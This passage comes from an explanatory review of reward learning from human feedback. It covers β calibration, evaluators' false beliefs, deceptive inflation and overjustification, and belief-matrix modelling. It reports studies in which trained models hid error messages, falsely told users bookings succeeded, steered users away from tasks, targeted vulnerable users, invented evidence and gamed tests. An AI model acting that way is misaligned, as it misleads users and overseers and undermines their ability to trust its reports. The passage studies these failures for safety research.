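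If the shopper keeps making the same error, a lower β delays the wrong conclusion but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the robot starts with equal probabilities that the shopper values the flashy packet at 1 more or 1 less than the cheap one. After one purchase of the flashy packet, the probability that the shopper prefers it rises to 73% with β = 1, but only to 52% with β = 0.1. If the shopper overlooks the cheap packet on 50 trips in a row, the probability reaches 99.3% even with β = 0.1.

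Some mistakes about the choice set do much more damage than others. Freedman and colleagues simulated a person demonstrating a route to a goal in each of four grids containing lava. The person always gave the best demonstration available to them, but the robot was wrong about which demonstrations were available. The researchers measured regret, which is how much less return the robot got than one that knew the real choice set. Negative regret means the mistake helped. For scale, reaching the goal was worth 2.

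| Could the person give the best demonstration? | Options the robot assumed | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too few | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too many | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| No, but the robot thought so | All the real ones, plus extras | 0.23 |
| No, but the robot thought so | Some missing, some extra | 2.06 |

The mistakes were almost harmless on average when the person could give the best demonstration. Freedman and colleagues proved that the average regret is exactly zero if the person would choose the same option from the actual set as from the set the robot assumes, and if the robot is as likely to assume too many options as too few. This is because swapping the two sets turns any loss into an equal gain. The result holds only on average, so a robot with a particular wrong assumption can still do badly.

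The last row is so much worse because the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's assumed set. Suppose someone can demonstrate only two routes, both long and full of lava, and picks the one with slightly less lava. If the robot's assumed set omits the other route and includes several shorter, safer ones, the robot will infer that the person turned down every better route because they like lava and long journeys, when they actually dislike both. Errors this large were rare. Each row summarises 24 trials, and the median regret was zero in every row, but regret reached 24.7 in the worst trial.

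Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should lean towards assuming a large choice set, which makes the reversal less likely. But a large set can also cause mistakes. In the peanuts example, the robot went wrong by including an option the shopper had not considered. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot also considered one that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. That difference alone caused a loss of 0.67. The sets in the main experiment were also random, so we can learn little from the averages about how often real people would cause each kind of mistake.

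If a person does something outside the choice set the robot assumed, the robot can detect that its assumption was wrong and fall back on safe behaviour. It gets no such warning when the person fails to notice an option.

### Measuring β instead of assuming it

Many projects set β to 1 or another convenient constant for every person and every kind of feedback. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested whether measuring β helps. They gave people a known reward function to pursue and found the β that best explained their choices. They then used that β to infer an unknown reward function.

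Most of the experiments used simulated people on a grid of coloured tiles, where each colour had its own reward. The researchers fitted β to 20 pieces of feedback, five for each of four known reward functions, and then inferred a new reward function from five more. When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted β led to much better behaviour than β = 1, and about as good as with the true β.

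Overestimating β did far more harm than underestimating it. If a person never makes mistakes, the true reward function fits their choices at least as well as any other, whatever β the system assumes. But when β is too high, a single mistake counts heavily against the true reward function. If someone accidentally picks an option whose reward is 2 lower than the alternative's, the true reward function gives that choice a probability of 12% with β = 1 but only 0.005% with β = 5, so almost any other explanation will fit the choice better. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers who are unsure of β to guess low. This slows learning, because each choice then counts as weaker evidence.

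The value of β also affects which questions a system should ask. Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations are most informative at first and comparisons later. Ghosal and colleagues found that this depends on how noisy the person is, even if they are equally noisy in both. A noisy person giving a demonstration has many options and will often choose one that reveals little, whereas a comparison can limit them to two options that reveal a lot. A system that overestimates β may therefore keep requesting demonstrations from someone who is bad at giving them.

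Simulated people with consistent biases were a harder test of how much β can account for. Some were short-sighted and undervalued later rewards, some paid too much attention to the most intense moments, and others were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen next. No value of β describes any of them exactly, but fitting β still helped with short-sightedness and the focus on intense moments. For people with both biases, average regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with the fitted β, and 0.05 with a perfect model of the biases, on a scale where 0 is ideal behaviour and 1 is no better than random. In many other cases the fitted β did much worse than the perfect model, and with optimism it did no better than β = 1.

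The failures had different causes. With optimistic people, the best β varied from one reward function to another, so a value measured on known rewards did not carry over to new ones. When the optimism was extreme, no combination of β and reward function came close to describing the behaviour. With extremely short-sighted people, the formula fitted well and the best β hardly varied. But many reward functions explained the behaviour about equally well, so a good fit does not guarantee that the system has found the right one.

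*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if the Boltzmann formula cannot explain people's behaviour when the reward is known, nobody can infer the correct reward from behaviour alone. That may be true of the exact reward, but the simulations with short-sighted people show that a wrong formula can still lead to nearly ideal behaviour. The paper's alternative allows for people who repeat the same mistakes, and it adapts to each person after a short period of observation. It predicted human behaviour better than the Boltzmann formula did, but the paper leaves using it to learn rewards for future work.

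Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven real people. They deliberately made demonstrating difficult by advancing the grid six times a second and letting the marker keep sliding if the person didn't react. Comparing two finished routes was easy and had no time limit. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, and the researchers fitted β on four of these functions and tested it on the fifth. Fitting β helped significantly with demonstrations (p = 0.02), and even more when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), but people were already nearly perfect at those. The 35 tests came from only seven people, so the p-values probably make the evidence look stronger than it is.

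These are early results from small grids and a simple driving simulator, but they agree with the more recent simulations by Baur and colleagues, in which wrong assumptions about demonstrations also did serious damage.

The main obstacle to using this method more widely is calibrating β. The people in the study could see on screen what each colour was worth, so the fitted β measured how well they pursued a stated goal. An evaluator judging a long mathematical proof has no such list of values. Engineers could calibrate β on short proofs whose correctness they already know, but the result would probably be too high for long proofs, and overestimating β is more dangerous than underestimating it.

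### One number for many people and situations

*Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) argues that models of human feedback need to be personal, contextual and dynamic. Conscientious people may evaluate a system differently from careless ones, and experts can judge situations that novices cannot. A doctor checking medical information is likely to take more care than someone using a phone assistant. People also learn how a system behaves, get tired and lose motivation, so the same person may give different feedback an hour later.

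Lindner and El-Assady's position paper poses 18 research questions but reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how much any of these factors matters. They also concede that researchers use simple models mainly because they make learning manageable, and that realistic ones will probably make it harder. They do identify a weakness in B-Pref, a benchmark that simulates irrational feedback such as mistakes, skipped questions and short-sightedness, which is that it is not based on human data.

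Using a separate β for each person, task and time of day would partly address this. It could account for a tired evaluator or a confusing interface. In principle, it could also account for attention that varies between questions, if the system could tell which questions got less of it. Differences in expertise are harder to handle, because they determine which situations a person can judge at all, and a person who cannot judge a situation may make errors that consistently lean one way.

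Suppose engineers measure β with pairs of table-cleaning attempts whose returns always differ by 2. In nine pairs out of ten, the difference is visible on the tabletop, and evaluators pick the better attempt 88% of the time, as they would with β = 1. In the tenth pair, the worse attempt leaves crumbs on the floor, where the evaluators cannot see them, so they pick it 88% of the time. Overall they choose correctly 80% of the time, so the fitted β is 0.7. The system then treats every choice as slightly weaker evidence about the reward, including the large majority that the evaluators judged well. Given enough comparisons, it will still wrongly learn that sweeping crumbs onto the floor is an improvement.

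## What systems learn when people choose on false beliefs

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI used people's choices to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched through a virtual camera, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, where it only looked as if it was grasping the ball. Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray described this in a blog post, *Learning from Human Preferences*, and Lang and colleagues cite it as a case of evaluators misinterpreting what they saw.

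Like the error about the crumbs on the floor, this one is consistent, so neither a different β nor more choices would correct it. Training also makes the mistake more common. At first the hand moves at random and rarely ends up in front of the ball, so evaluators judge most clips correctly. But if they prefer the few misleading clips, the system learns to produce more of them, until people misjudge most of what it does. The error rate measured before training can therefore be much lower than the rate afterwards.

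### How looking good becomes the goal

Lang and colleagues make one change to the basic theory. Their evaluator still follows the Boltzmann model, but compares *apparent returns* instead of true ones. The apparent return of a trajectory is the return the evaluator expects it to have, given what they saw and what they believe:

apparent return = Σ (probability the evaluator gives to T) × (true return of T)

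where the sum runs over every trajectory T that the evaluator thinks may have happened. The evaluator's values are correct in this model. They would judge any trajectory properly if they knew it had occurred, and their only mistake is about which one did.

Suppose a table-cleaning robot can either collect the crumbs carefully but leave a few on the table, for a true return of 2, or sweep them all onto the floor, for a true return of −1. The evaluator sees only the tabletop. When it is spotless, they think there is a 90% chance that the crumbs are in the bin, which would be worth 3, and a 10% chance that they are on the floor. Sweeping therefore has an apparent return of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−1) = 2.6. Nothing about the careful attempt is hidden, so its apparent return is 2. With β = 1, the evaluator prefers sweeping 65% of the time.

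Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything. It converts the 65% into a difference in return, as in the basic theory, and estimates that sweeping is better by 0.6, although it is worse by 3. The same happens with every other pair, so the system learns each trajectory's apparent return, up to an added constant, and treats it as the true return. Further training then searches for the policy with the highest average apparent return.

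This result is exact when there are unlimited comparisons, the fitted model can give any score to a whole trajectory, and each trajectory always looks the same to the evaluator. Different trajectories may look alike. If a camera sometimes failed at random, the percentages would mix several views of one trajectory, and their logarithms would no longer give its average apparent return. Lang and colleagues show that the result also holds for direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative to RLHF that trains a system on comparisons without fitting a separate reward function.

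Lang and colleagues give an example in which evaluators cannot steer training to the best policy, whatever rule they use to choose. A system can produce outcome A or outcome B with certainty, or it can try for C, which is the best policy but occasionally ends in A. B and C look identical. If the evaluators favour the appearance B and C share, training settles on B, which guarantees it. If they favour A, training settles on A. The problem arises because the evaluators cannot tell B from C.

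### Gaining from two kinds of mistake

The *overestimation error* of a trajectory is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, and the *underestimation error* is the amount by which its apparent return falls short. Either error is zero when the returns do not differ in that direction. When the robot sweeps crumbs onto the floor, the evaluator overestimates the result by 3.6. If a better robot put every crumb in the bin, the tabletop would look the same, and the evaluator would underestimate the result by 0.4. A policy's error of either kind is the average over the trajectories it produces.

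Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two ways training can go wrong. They define each relative to a reference policy, which in their main result is the truly best policy.

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference policy, and also a higher average apparent return.
- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy, but also a lower average true return.

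Sweeping crumbs onto the floor is deceptive inflation. "Deceptive" here means that training has favoured a policy because it gives people false beliefs, whether or not the robot intends anything.

Overjustification lowers the true return even though it leaves the evaluator better informed. Suppose the better robot can carry its full dustpan past the camera before emptying it. The time this wastes lowers its true return from 3 to 2.8, but its apparent return rises from 2.6 to 2.8 because the evaluator no longer has any doubt about the crumbs. Training will therefore teach the robot to carry its dustpan past the camera every time. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

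Under their main theorem, a policy that is best by apparent return but not by true return must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to a truly best policy. This again requires that a given trajectory always look the same. For every trajectory, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals the apparent return minus the true return, and the same holds for averages. The policy that training selects has an apparent return at least as high as the truly best policy's and a lower true return, so the gap between its apparent and true returns must be larger. That gap can be larger only if the evaluator overestimates more, underestimates less, or both.

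For the first robot, switching from careful cleaning to sweeping raises the apparent return by 0.6 and lowers the true return by 3. The gap between the two returns therefore grows by 3.6, entirely from overestimation.

The theorem does not quantify how much value is lost, and a misled evaluator does not always lead to a bad policy. In some of the paper's examples, the evaluator overestimates a policy that is still the best one. In another, training selects a policy that is better than it looks but misses an even better one, because the evaluator cannot tell that one from a disaster. A system can even learn to manage the appearance of things it did not cause. It may be evaluated more favorably if it hides bad luck at the start of an episode, or if it gives up some true return to reveal good luck.

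### A hidden error and a long log

Lang and colleagues work through two cases in which an AI assistant installs software and the evaluator sees only a log of messages.

In the first example, the assistant installs drivers for an Nvidia graphics card, which is worth 1. It may then try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on the card. Success is worth 10 and failure −5. The assistant can also add a short instruction that discards any error message. A failure hidden this way is worth −6 if the evaluator's dislike of having errors hidden counts for 1.

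If the log shows that the drivers were installed but contains nothing about CUDA, the assistant either stopped after the drivers or hid a failed CUDA installation. The evaluator's suspicion is the probability they give to a hidden failure. The table shows average returns for two combinations of suspicion and the chance that CUDA installs successfully.

| After installing the drivers | True return (50% chance of success) | Apparent return (50% suspicion) | True return (10% chance of success) | Apparent return (90% suspicion) |
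|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With a 50% chance of success, trying openly is best, but RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. This changes when the evaluator has a strong enough suspicion that a silent log hides a failure. A visible failure has a total return of −4, including the drivers, while a silent log has an apparent return of 1 minus 6 times the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure. Hiding the error therefore looks better until that probability reaches 5/6, or 83%. In general, the threshold is 5/(5 + r), where r is the extra penalty for hiding a failure. With r = 5, a suspicion of 50% would be enough to make the assistant report its errors.

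More suspicion can do harm when CUDA is unlikely to install. With a 10% chance of success, the assistant should stop after the drivers. But an evaluator with 90% suspicion reads the silent log as a hidden failure, so RLHF selects an open attempt that fails nine times out of ten. The assistant loses 3.5 on average to show that it is hiding nothing, which is called overjustification.

Hiding errors looks better than stopping, whatever the evaluator believes about silent logs. Stopping always produces a silent log, while an attempt with hidden errors produces one only when it fails and otherwise produces a visible success. Lang and colleagues show that the evaluator therefore prefers the wrong policy whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, the range in which stopping is best.

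In the second case, the assistant installs the programming language Python and may then add NumPy, a library for numerical work. The normal setting now logs only errors, so a log that does not mention NumPy could mean either that it installed without trouble or that the assistant never tried. The assistant can also switch on detailed logging, which would confirm a successful install but produce a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. Relative to stopping after Python, success is worth 5, success with a long log 4, and failure −1. The chance of success is 50%. The evaluator's trust is the probability they assign to NumPy having been installed when the log does not mention it.

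| After installing Python | True return | Apparent return at 90% trust | Apparent return at 10% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install NumPy, normal log | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install NumPy, long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the evaluator is trusting, it gives credit for work the assistant never did, so the assistant learns to stop. If the evaluator is distrustful, the assistant learns to produce long logs. The switch happens at 30% trust, calculated from (p(6 − r) − 1)/5, where p is the chance of success and r is now the penalty for the long log. The assistant never learns the best policy, a normal installation, whatever the level of trust. A successful installation looks exactly like stopping to the evaluator, and a failed one is visible, so stopping always looks better.

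Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds by fitting a reward function to the choice probabilities of a simulated evaluator, then finding the best policy for that reward function. The behaviour changed exactly where the theory predicted in the CUDA case, and matched the prediction in all but four of the settings they tried in the NumPy case. Because the evaluator was simulated, these results confirm the calculation but don't show how suspicious real people are, or whether they form anything like a probability when they read a log.

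The one exception is an evaluator who knows exactly which policy the system follows, understands how the environment works and reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule. For this evaluator, the average apparent return of every policy equals its average true return. In the CUDA case, they would read a silent log as a certain failure if it came from the policy that hides errors, and as a sign that the policy had stopped if it came from the one that stops. They could even work out each policy's expected return without looking at any logs. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. Training keeps changing the policy, so the evaluator would also need to know about every change.

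### People judging answers and programs

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) reports the best-known experiment with human judges on whether training exploits people's mistakes. The evaluators had access to everything they needed, but little time to use it.

Wen and colleagues compared a language model's outputs before and after RLHF on two tasks, sampling 250 problems for each. In the first, the model chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. People had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, people had ten minutes to judge whether a program solved a programming problem correctly, and could write their own tests and run it. Wen and colleagues recruited 35 experienced readers for the questions and 10 students with programming experience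 for the programs. They paid the evaluators more for correct judgments and didn't tell them which outputs came from before RLHF and which from after.

They trained the question-answering model in two ways. One used a reward model fitted to human judgments of similar arguments. The other used a general reward model fitted to data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. For programming, there were too few human judgments to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The correlation between this reward and people's verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

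| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, so most of the extra approval went to wrong outputs. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward, people were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two possible answers, which is worse than tossing a coin and so cannot come from random error alone.

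The evaluators seemed to try at least as hard after the models were trained. On the programs, they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests than before. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators got worse, depending on the setup, so the result was not caused by a few gullible people. After training, the question-answering model made more consistent arguments and invented more convincing evidence. The programs became harder to read and better at passing the simple tests that people tend to write. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test that the evaluators wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's full set of tests, compared with 58% for the earlier model's program.

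The three-minute time limit probably accounts for much of the error rate of over 40% before training. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read, so they could do little more than search for key phrases. The limit was the same after training, so it cannot explain the increase on its own. But inventing evidence helps a model only if people have no time to check it, and Wen and colleagues did not test whether the increase would shrink with longer limits or more expert judges. They point out that much of the feedback used in practice comes from anonymous users who spend about a minute on each judgment.

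A more serious objection concerns the training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code for their 2026 post, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, and report major bugs that made the setup unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking, where a system raises its score without doing the task better. They describe problems in all three setups. When they corrected one and repeated the experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute the general idea that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

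As a check, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead of the flawed rewards. These models became more accurate and, when wrong, misled people far less often. This suggests that the basic training procedure worked, but the check could not reveal faults in the reward signals because it did not use them.

If the critics are right, the study shows that people can become much worse at judging a model's outputs after training pushes the model hard towards a flawed reward, but not that ordinary RLHF has this effect. One failed replication leaves open whether the results hold in the other two setups, but the figures in the table are weak evidence about how much commercial systems mislead their evaluators.

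### Simulated users and a failed booking

Micah Carroll, one of the critics, had earlier helped lead a study that found misleading behaviour in a different setting. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a thumbs up or thumbs down from the user instead of comparisons by paid evaluators. Other language models simulated the users. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developers had already trained it to avoid harmful answers.

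One of the four settings closely resembles the CUDA example. A user asks the assistant to book a flight or something similar, and the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the assistant mentioned the error. During training, the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to cast doubt on whether the user should travel, or to keep asking for details as if it had not yet tried to book.

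Williams and colleagues then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the assistant from learning to lie about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of making them, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. As in the NumPy example, if a visible failure would lower approval, a system can avoid that risk by not doing the task, provided that the evaluator does not realise what they have missed. A filter that catches false statements does not remove this incentive.

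The other three settings concern a different weakness. In one, users tell a chatbot therapist that they want to do something harmful and reward it for agreeing. In another, they ask political questions and like answers that match their views. In the third, they ask whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and if they go ahead, they enjoy it at first and rate the assistant higher. These users can see the assistant's replies in full. They mislead the system by valuing agreement or short-term pleasure over their long-term interests, so these results are not evidence about hidden events.

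The therapy setting shows how a low average error rate can mislead. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A β fitted to all the users' feedback would suggest that evaluators were very reliable, even though the system had learned to exploit the few who were not. In the main experiment, the background information hinted that these users were gullible, but Williams and colleagues report that the result did not depend on this. Paid evaluators are harder to target because a model usually has no information about who will judge its answer.

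Ordinary safety tests would have missed much of this harmful behaviour. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language often barely changed after training, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference disappeared. Mixing in safety data, even as 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting.

The study's main weakness is that the researchers determined how the users would react. The study shows that a simple training method can find and exploit a consistent error, often within a few rounds, but it doesn't show how many real users make such errors. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of users would be enough. They also cite the human experiment by Wen and colleagues as evidence that their findings are realistic, but that experiment is now weaker evidence. Hidden failures require fewer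 assumptions about users than the therapy setting does, because a user who cannot see an error message does not have to be gullible to believe that the booking went through.

The harmful behaviour also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Williams and colleagues expected stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective, but their training over longer conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to test this properly.

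### When the evaluator's mistakes are predictable

More recently, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) studied whether a very capable system would learn to tell the truth if people rewarded it for answers they believed. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the system answers questions about the world, including things its evaluator cannot observe. The evaluator rewards an answer if it matches their own best guess. An answer is *honest* if it is what the system itself considers most likely. An *evaluation simulator* always gives the answer the evaluator would believe.

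Suppose engineers ask the table-cleaning robot whether the floor is clean, and its sensors show that it isn't. The evaluator sees a spotless tabletop and, 88% of the time, believes the floor is clean. The robot is then rewarded 88% of the time if it says "clean" and 12% of the time if it says "dirty". If the evaluator instead made random slips, and wrongly believed the floor was clean only 12% of the time, the honest answer would earn more reward. Even frequent mistakes reward dishonesty only if, given what the system can observe, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Friedl and colleagues call these *learnable mistakes*.

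They prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every *robustly capable* system (one that always finds the policy with the highest expected reward) is dishonest. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the system is rewarded for matching the evaluator and can predict the evaluator's mistakes. It is harder to show that the system believes something other than what it reports. The proof uses an earlier theorem that any system that does well under enough changes to its environment must have learned an accurate model of that environment, so the system's model includes the crumbs even when it reports that the floor is clean.

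A second theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes during training. If the engineers ask only about the part of the floor that the camera shows, the honest robot and the simulator give the same answers and earn the same rewards, so nothing in training favors one over the other. The two give different answers if someone later asks about the floor under the table, where the evaluator would be wrong. Friedl and colleagues conclude that a training method that does not favor some equally capable systems over others cannot guarantee an honest one.

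The assumptions limit how far each theorem reaches:

- Both theorems assume that questions have clear meanings, and that the system and the engineers divide the world into the same set of facts.
- The first theorem covers only cases where the answer affects nothing but the reward. This leaves out an assistant that changes what the evaluator will see, for example by discarding an error message. It also requires that the best policy depends on the circumstances, and it holds for almost all environments, not every one.
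- The first theorem describes systems that respond perfectly to every relevant change in their environment, and no real system does.
- The second theorem says that training *may* produce a simulator, without saying how likely this is. If training tends to favour honest systems for some other reason, for instance because honesty is simpler to learn, the result could still be good in practice.

The second theorem also applies only to training in which a system is evaluated by its behaviour. Methods that examine the system's internal workings could in principle distinguish the honest robot from the simulator, but Friedl and colleagues offer no such method.

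Their evaluator has an accurate model of the world and errs only for lack of information, whereas a real evaluator may also misunderstand what they see. In either case, the engineers could correct for a mistake like the one about the floor if they knew what the evaluator believed on seeing a clean table.

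## The view that the person's beliefs should be modelled

The evaluators who approved of a robot hand hovering in front of a ball thought it was holding the ball. Lang and Forré point out that anyone who knew this could have learned from the approval that the evaluators liked grasping. They propose crediting each choice to the behaviour the evaluator believed they saw, not to what happened. Engineers then don't need to correct the evaluators' mistakes, as long as they know what the mistakes are.

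### The belief matrix

Lang and colleagues write the evaluator's beliefs as a table called the *belief matrix*, or B. It has a row for each observation the evaluator might make and a column for each trajectory that might have happened. Each entry is the probability the evaluator gives to that trajectory after making that observation, so every row adds to 1. For the table-cleaning robot, the row for a spotless tabletop has 0.9 under "crumbs in the bin" and 0.1 under "crumbs on the floor".

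The apparent return of a view o is the average of the true returns, weighted by the probabilities in its row. This is written (B·G)(o), and the choice formula becomes

P(o over o′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β((B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′))))

B is the grounding function in reward-rational choice, because it maps what the evaluator picked to the trajectories they had in mind. If the evaluator sees and understands everything, each row of B contains a single 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary Boltzmann model.

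The probabilities don't have to be sensible. An evaluator could reach them by Bayes' rule, starting from some idea of which policies the system might follow, but the theory applies equally well to a very gullible evaluator.

Only one step of training changes. The system estimates the return of every trajectory the evaluator considers possible, averages these estimates using the probabilities in B, and predicts the evaluator's choice from the averages instead of from the estimated returns of the two recorded trajectories. The engineers therefore have to supply both B and β.

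### Two outcomes that look alike

Suppose an assistant can visibly skip a task, which is worth 0. If it attempts the task, it either succeeds, which is worth 10, or fails and conceals the failure, which is worth −20. Success and concealed failure produce the same log. An evaluator who sees this log thinks there is a 90% chance of success, so the log's apparent return is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. With β = 0.2, the evaluator prefers this log to a skipped task 80% of the time.

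Engineers who know B and β can calculate the average of 7 from the 80%, but they can't recover the two true returns from that average. If success were worth 5 and concealed failure 25, the average would also be 7. An evaluator with those values would make the same choices, despite preferring a concealed failure to a success. Infinitely many pairs of returns give this average, because taking 1 away from success and adding 9 to concealed failure leaves it unchanged. More comparisons of the same log with a skipped task will not narrow down the possible pairs.

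Showing evaluators something different can help. Suppose some of them see a shorter log that is also the same for success and concealed failure, but leaves them thinking the two are equally likely.

| True returns of success and concealed failure | Full log (90% belief in success) | Short log (50% belief in success) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and −20 | Worth 7, preferred to skipping 80% of the time | Worth −5, preferred to skipping 27% of the time |
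| 5 and 25 | Worth 7, preferred to skipping 80% of the time | Worth 15, preferred to skipping 95% of the time |

If evaluators prefer the short log to a skipped task 27% of the time, only 10 and −20 fit both percentages. The short log helps because it changes evaluators' beliefs by an amount the engineers know, even though it gives evaluators no more information about what happened. A more suspicious colleague who reads the full log and puts the odds at 50/50 would be just as useful, provided the colleague and the evaluator have the same values.

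### What a known belief matrix leaves open

Lang and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Even if the engineers know B and β exactly and have unlimited choices, they can infer the return function only up to an added constant and what the paper calls the *ambiguity*. A change to the return function belongs to the ambiguity if it leaves every apparent return the same and could result from changing the rewards of individual steps. In symbols, the ambiguity is

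ker B ∩ im Γ

where ker B contains the changes that B averages to zero, Γ is the operation that adds up the rewards of steps into returns, and im Γ contains every return function it can produce. In the example, the change from 10 and −20 to 5 and 25 is in ker B because 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 45 = 0.

The proof starts from the basic theory, under which unlimited choices determine the apparent returns up to a constant. B leaves a constant unchanged because each of its rows sums to 1. Two return functions therefore lead to the same choices exactly when they differ by a constant plus a function that B averages to zero.

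Unlike potential shaping, the ambiguity can change which policy is best. No learning algorithm can remove it without further assumptions, because the data would be identical under either return function.

If two trajectories always look the same, B has more columns than rows and must lose some information. The ambiguity can still be zero, because rewards are assigned to steps and the same steps occur in other trajectories. It is zero in the NumPy example, even though a silent log could mean either that the assistant installed NumPy or that it stopped after installing Python. The evaluator can recognise three other outcomes with certainty: doing nothing, failing to install NumPy without Python, and failing to install it with Python. The difference in return between the two failures is the reward for installing Python. Adding this to the return of doing nothing gives the return of stopping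 after Python, and the rest of the return that the evaluator attributes to the silent log must come from a successful installation. Feedback from an evaluator with 90% trust is then enough to infer everything that matters.

In the CUDA example, however, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant arranged to discard error messages, so the evaluator's choices reveal only the average return of the two kinds of success. Both have a true return of 11, including the drivers. But if the evaluator thinks they are equally likely, the choices fit equally well with a return of 1 when error messages are left visible and 21 when they are suppressed. A system that inferred those returns would learn to hide errors even though its model of the evaluator was perfect.

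Random noise is easier to deal with than a permanent blind spot. Lang and colleagues give conditions under which noisy views leave no ambiguity, even if the system does not know which view the evaluator got. The evaluator must reason by Bayes' rule and must not rule out any trajectory in advance, and the noise must not make the trajectories statistically indistinguishable. These conditions can hold for a camera that sometimes shows one scene as another, but not for one that never shows the floor.

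### Errors in the belief matrix

Engineers will at best know B approximately. A further theorem shows that if the ambiguity is zero, small enough errors in B cause only small errors in the inferred return function, and so a limited loss when a system is trained on it. The bound grows in proportion to the error in B, and also grows as B comes closer to losing information.

The second factor can matter more. In the example with two logs, suppose the engineers think the short log leaves the evaluator 60% confident of success, when the true figure is 50%. They infer returns of 11 for success and −29 for concealed failure, instead of 10 and −20, which still discourages concealment. Now suppose the short log hardly changes the evaluator's mind and leaves them 85% confident, so its apparent return is 5.5. If the engineers overestimate the evaluator's confidence by the same ten percentage points,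 they infer returns of 4 for success and 34 for concealed failure. Modelling beliefs is therefore most reliable when the evaluator's beliefs differ a lot from view to view.

### Four simulated cases

Lang and colleagues tested the method on the CUDA and NumPy examples with the same kind of simulation they used to check their thresholds. This time they fitted the reward function twice to the choices between all 28 pairs of trajectories, once assuming the evaluator saw everything and once using the true belief matrix. All ten runs of each version led to the same policy.

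| Case | Standard RLHF | With beliefs modelled | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion | Try, hide errors | Try, hide errors | Try, show errors |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion | Try, show errors | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 90% trust | Stop | Install, normal log | Install, normal log |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 10% trust | Install, long log | Install, normal log | Install, normal log |

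Modelling beliefs led to the best policy in three of the four cases, while standard RLHF did so in none. But the theory guarantees success only in the two NumPy cases. Both CUDA cases have the ambiguity about the two kinds of successful installation, so the fitting procedure could have produced many return functions. It produced a harmful one in the first case and a harmless one in the second, which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck.

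The researchers supplied the correct B, so the simulation shows that the method works as the mathematics predicts, but not that anyone could use it with real evaluators. Modelling beliefs can also give worse results than standard RLHF. In one of the paper's examples, some return functions that fit the evaluator's choices perfectly lead to worse policies. If ambiguity remains, a system would need a way to choose a safe return function or act cautiously, and Lang and colleagues leave both to future research.

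### Beliefs about features

A complete belief matrix is enormous even for tiny environments. A hand that can make three moves on a two-by-two grid, from one of four starting positions, has 500 possible trajectories, and no evaluator assigns a probability to each of them. Lang and Forré therefore replace trajectories with *features*, which are properties the evaluator cares about, such as whether a program is simple or has a security flaw.

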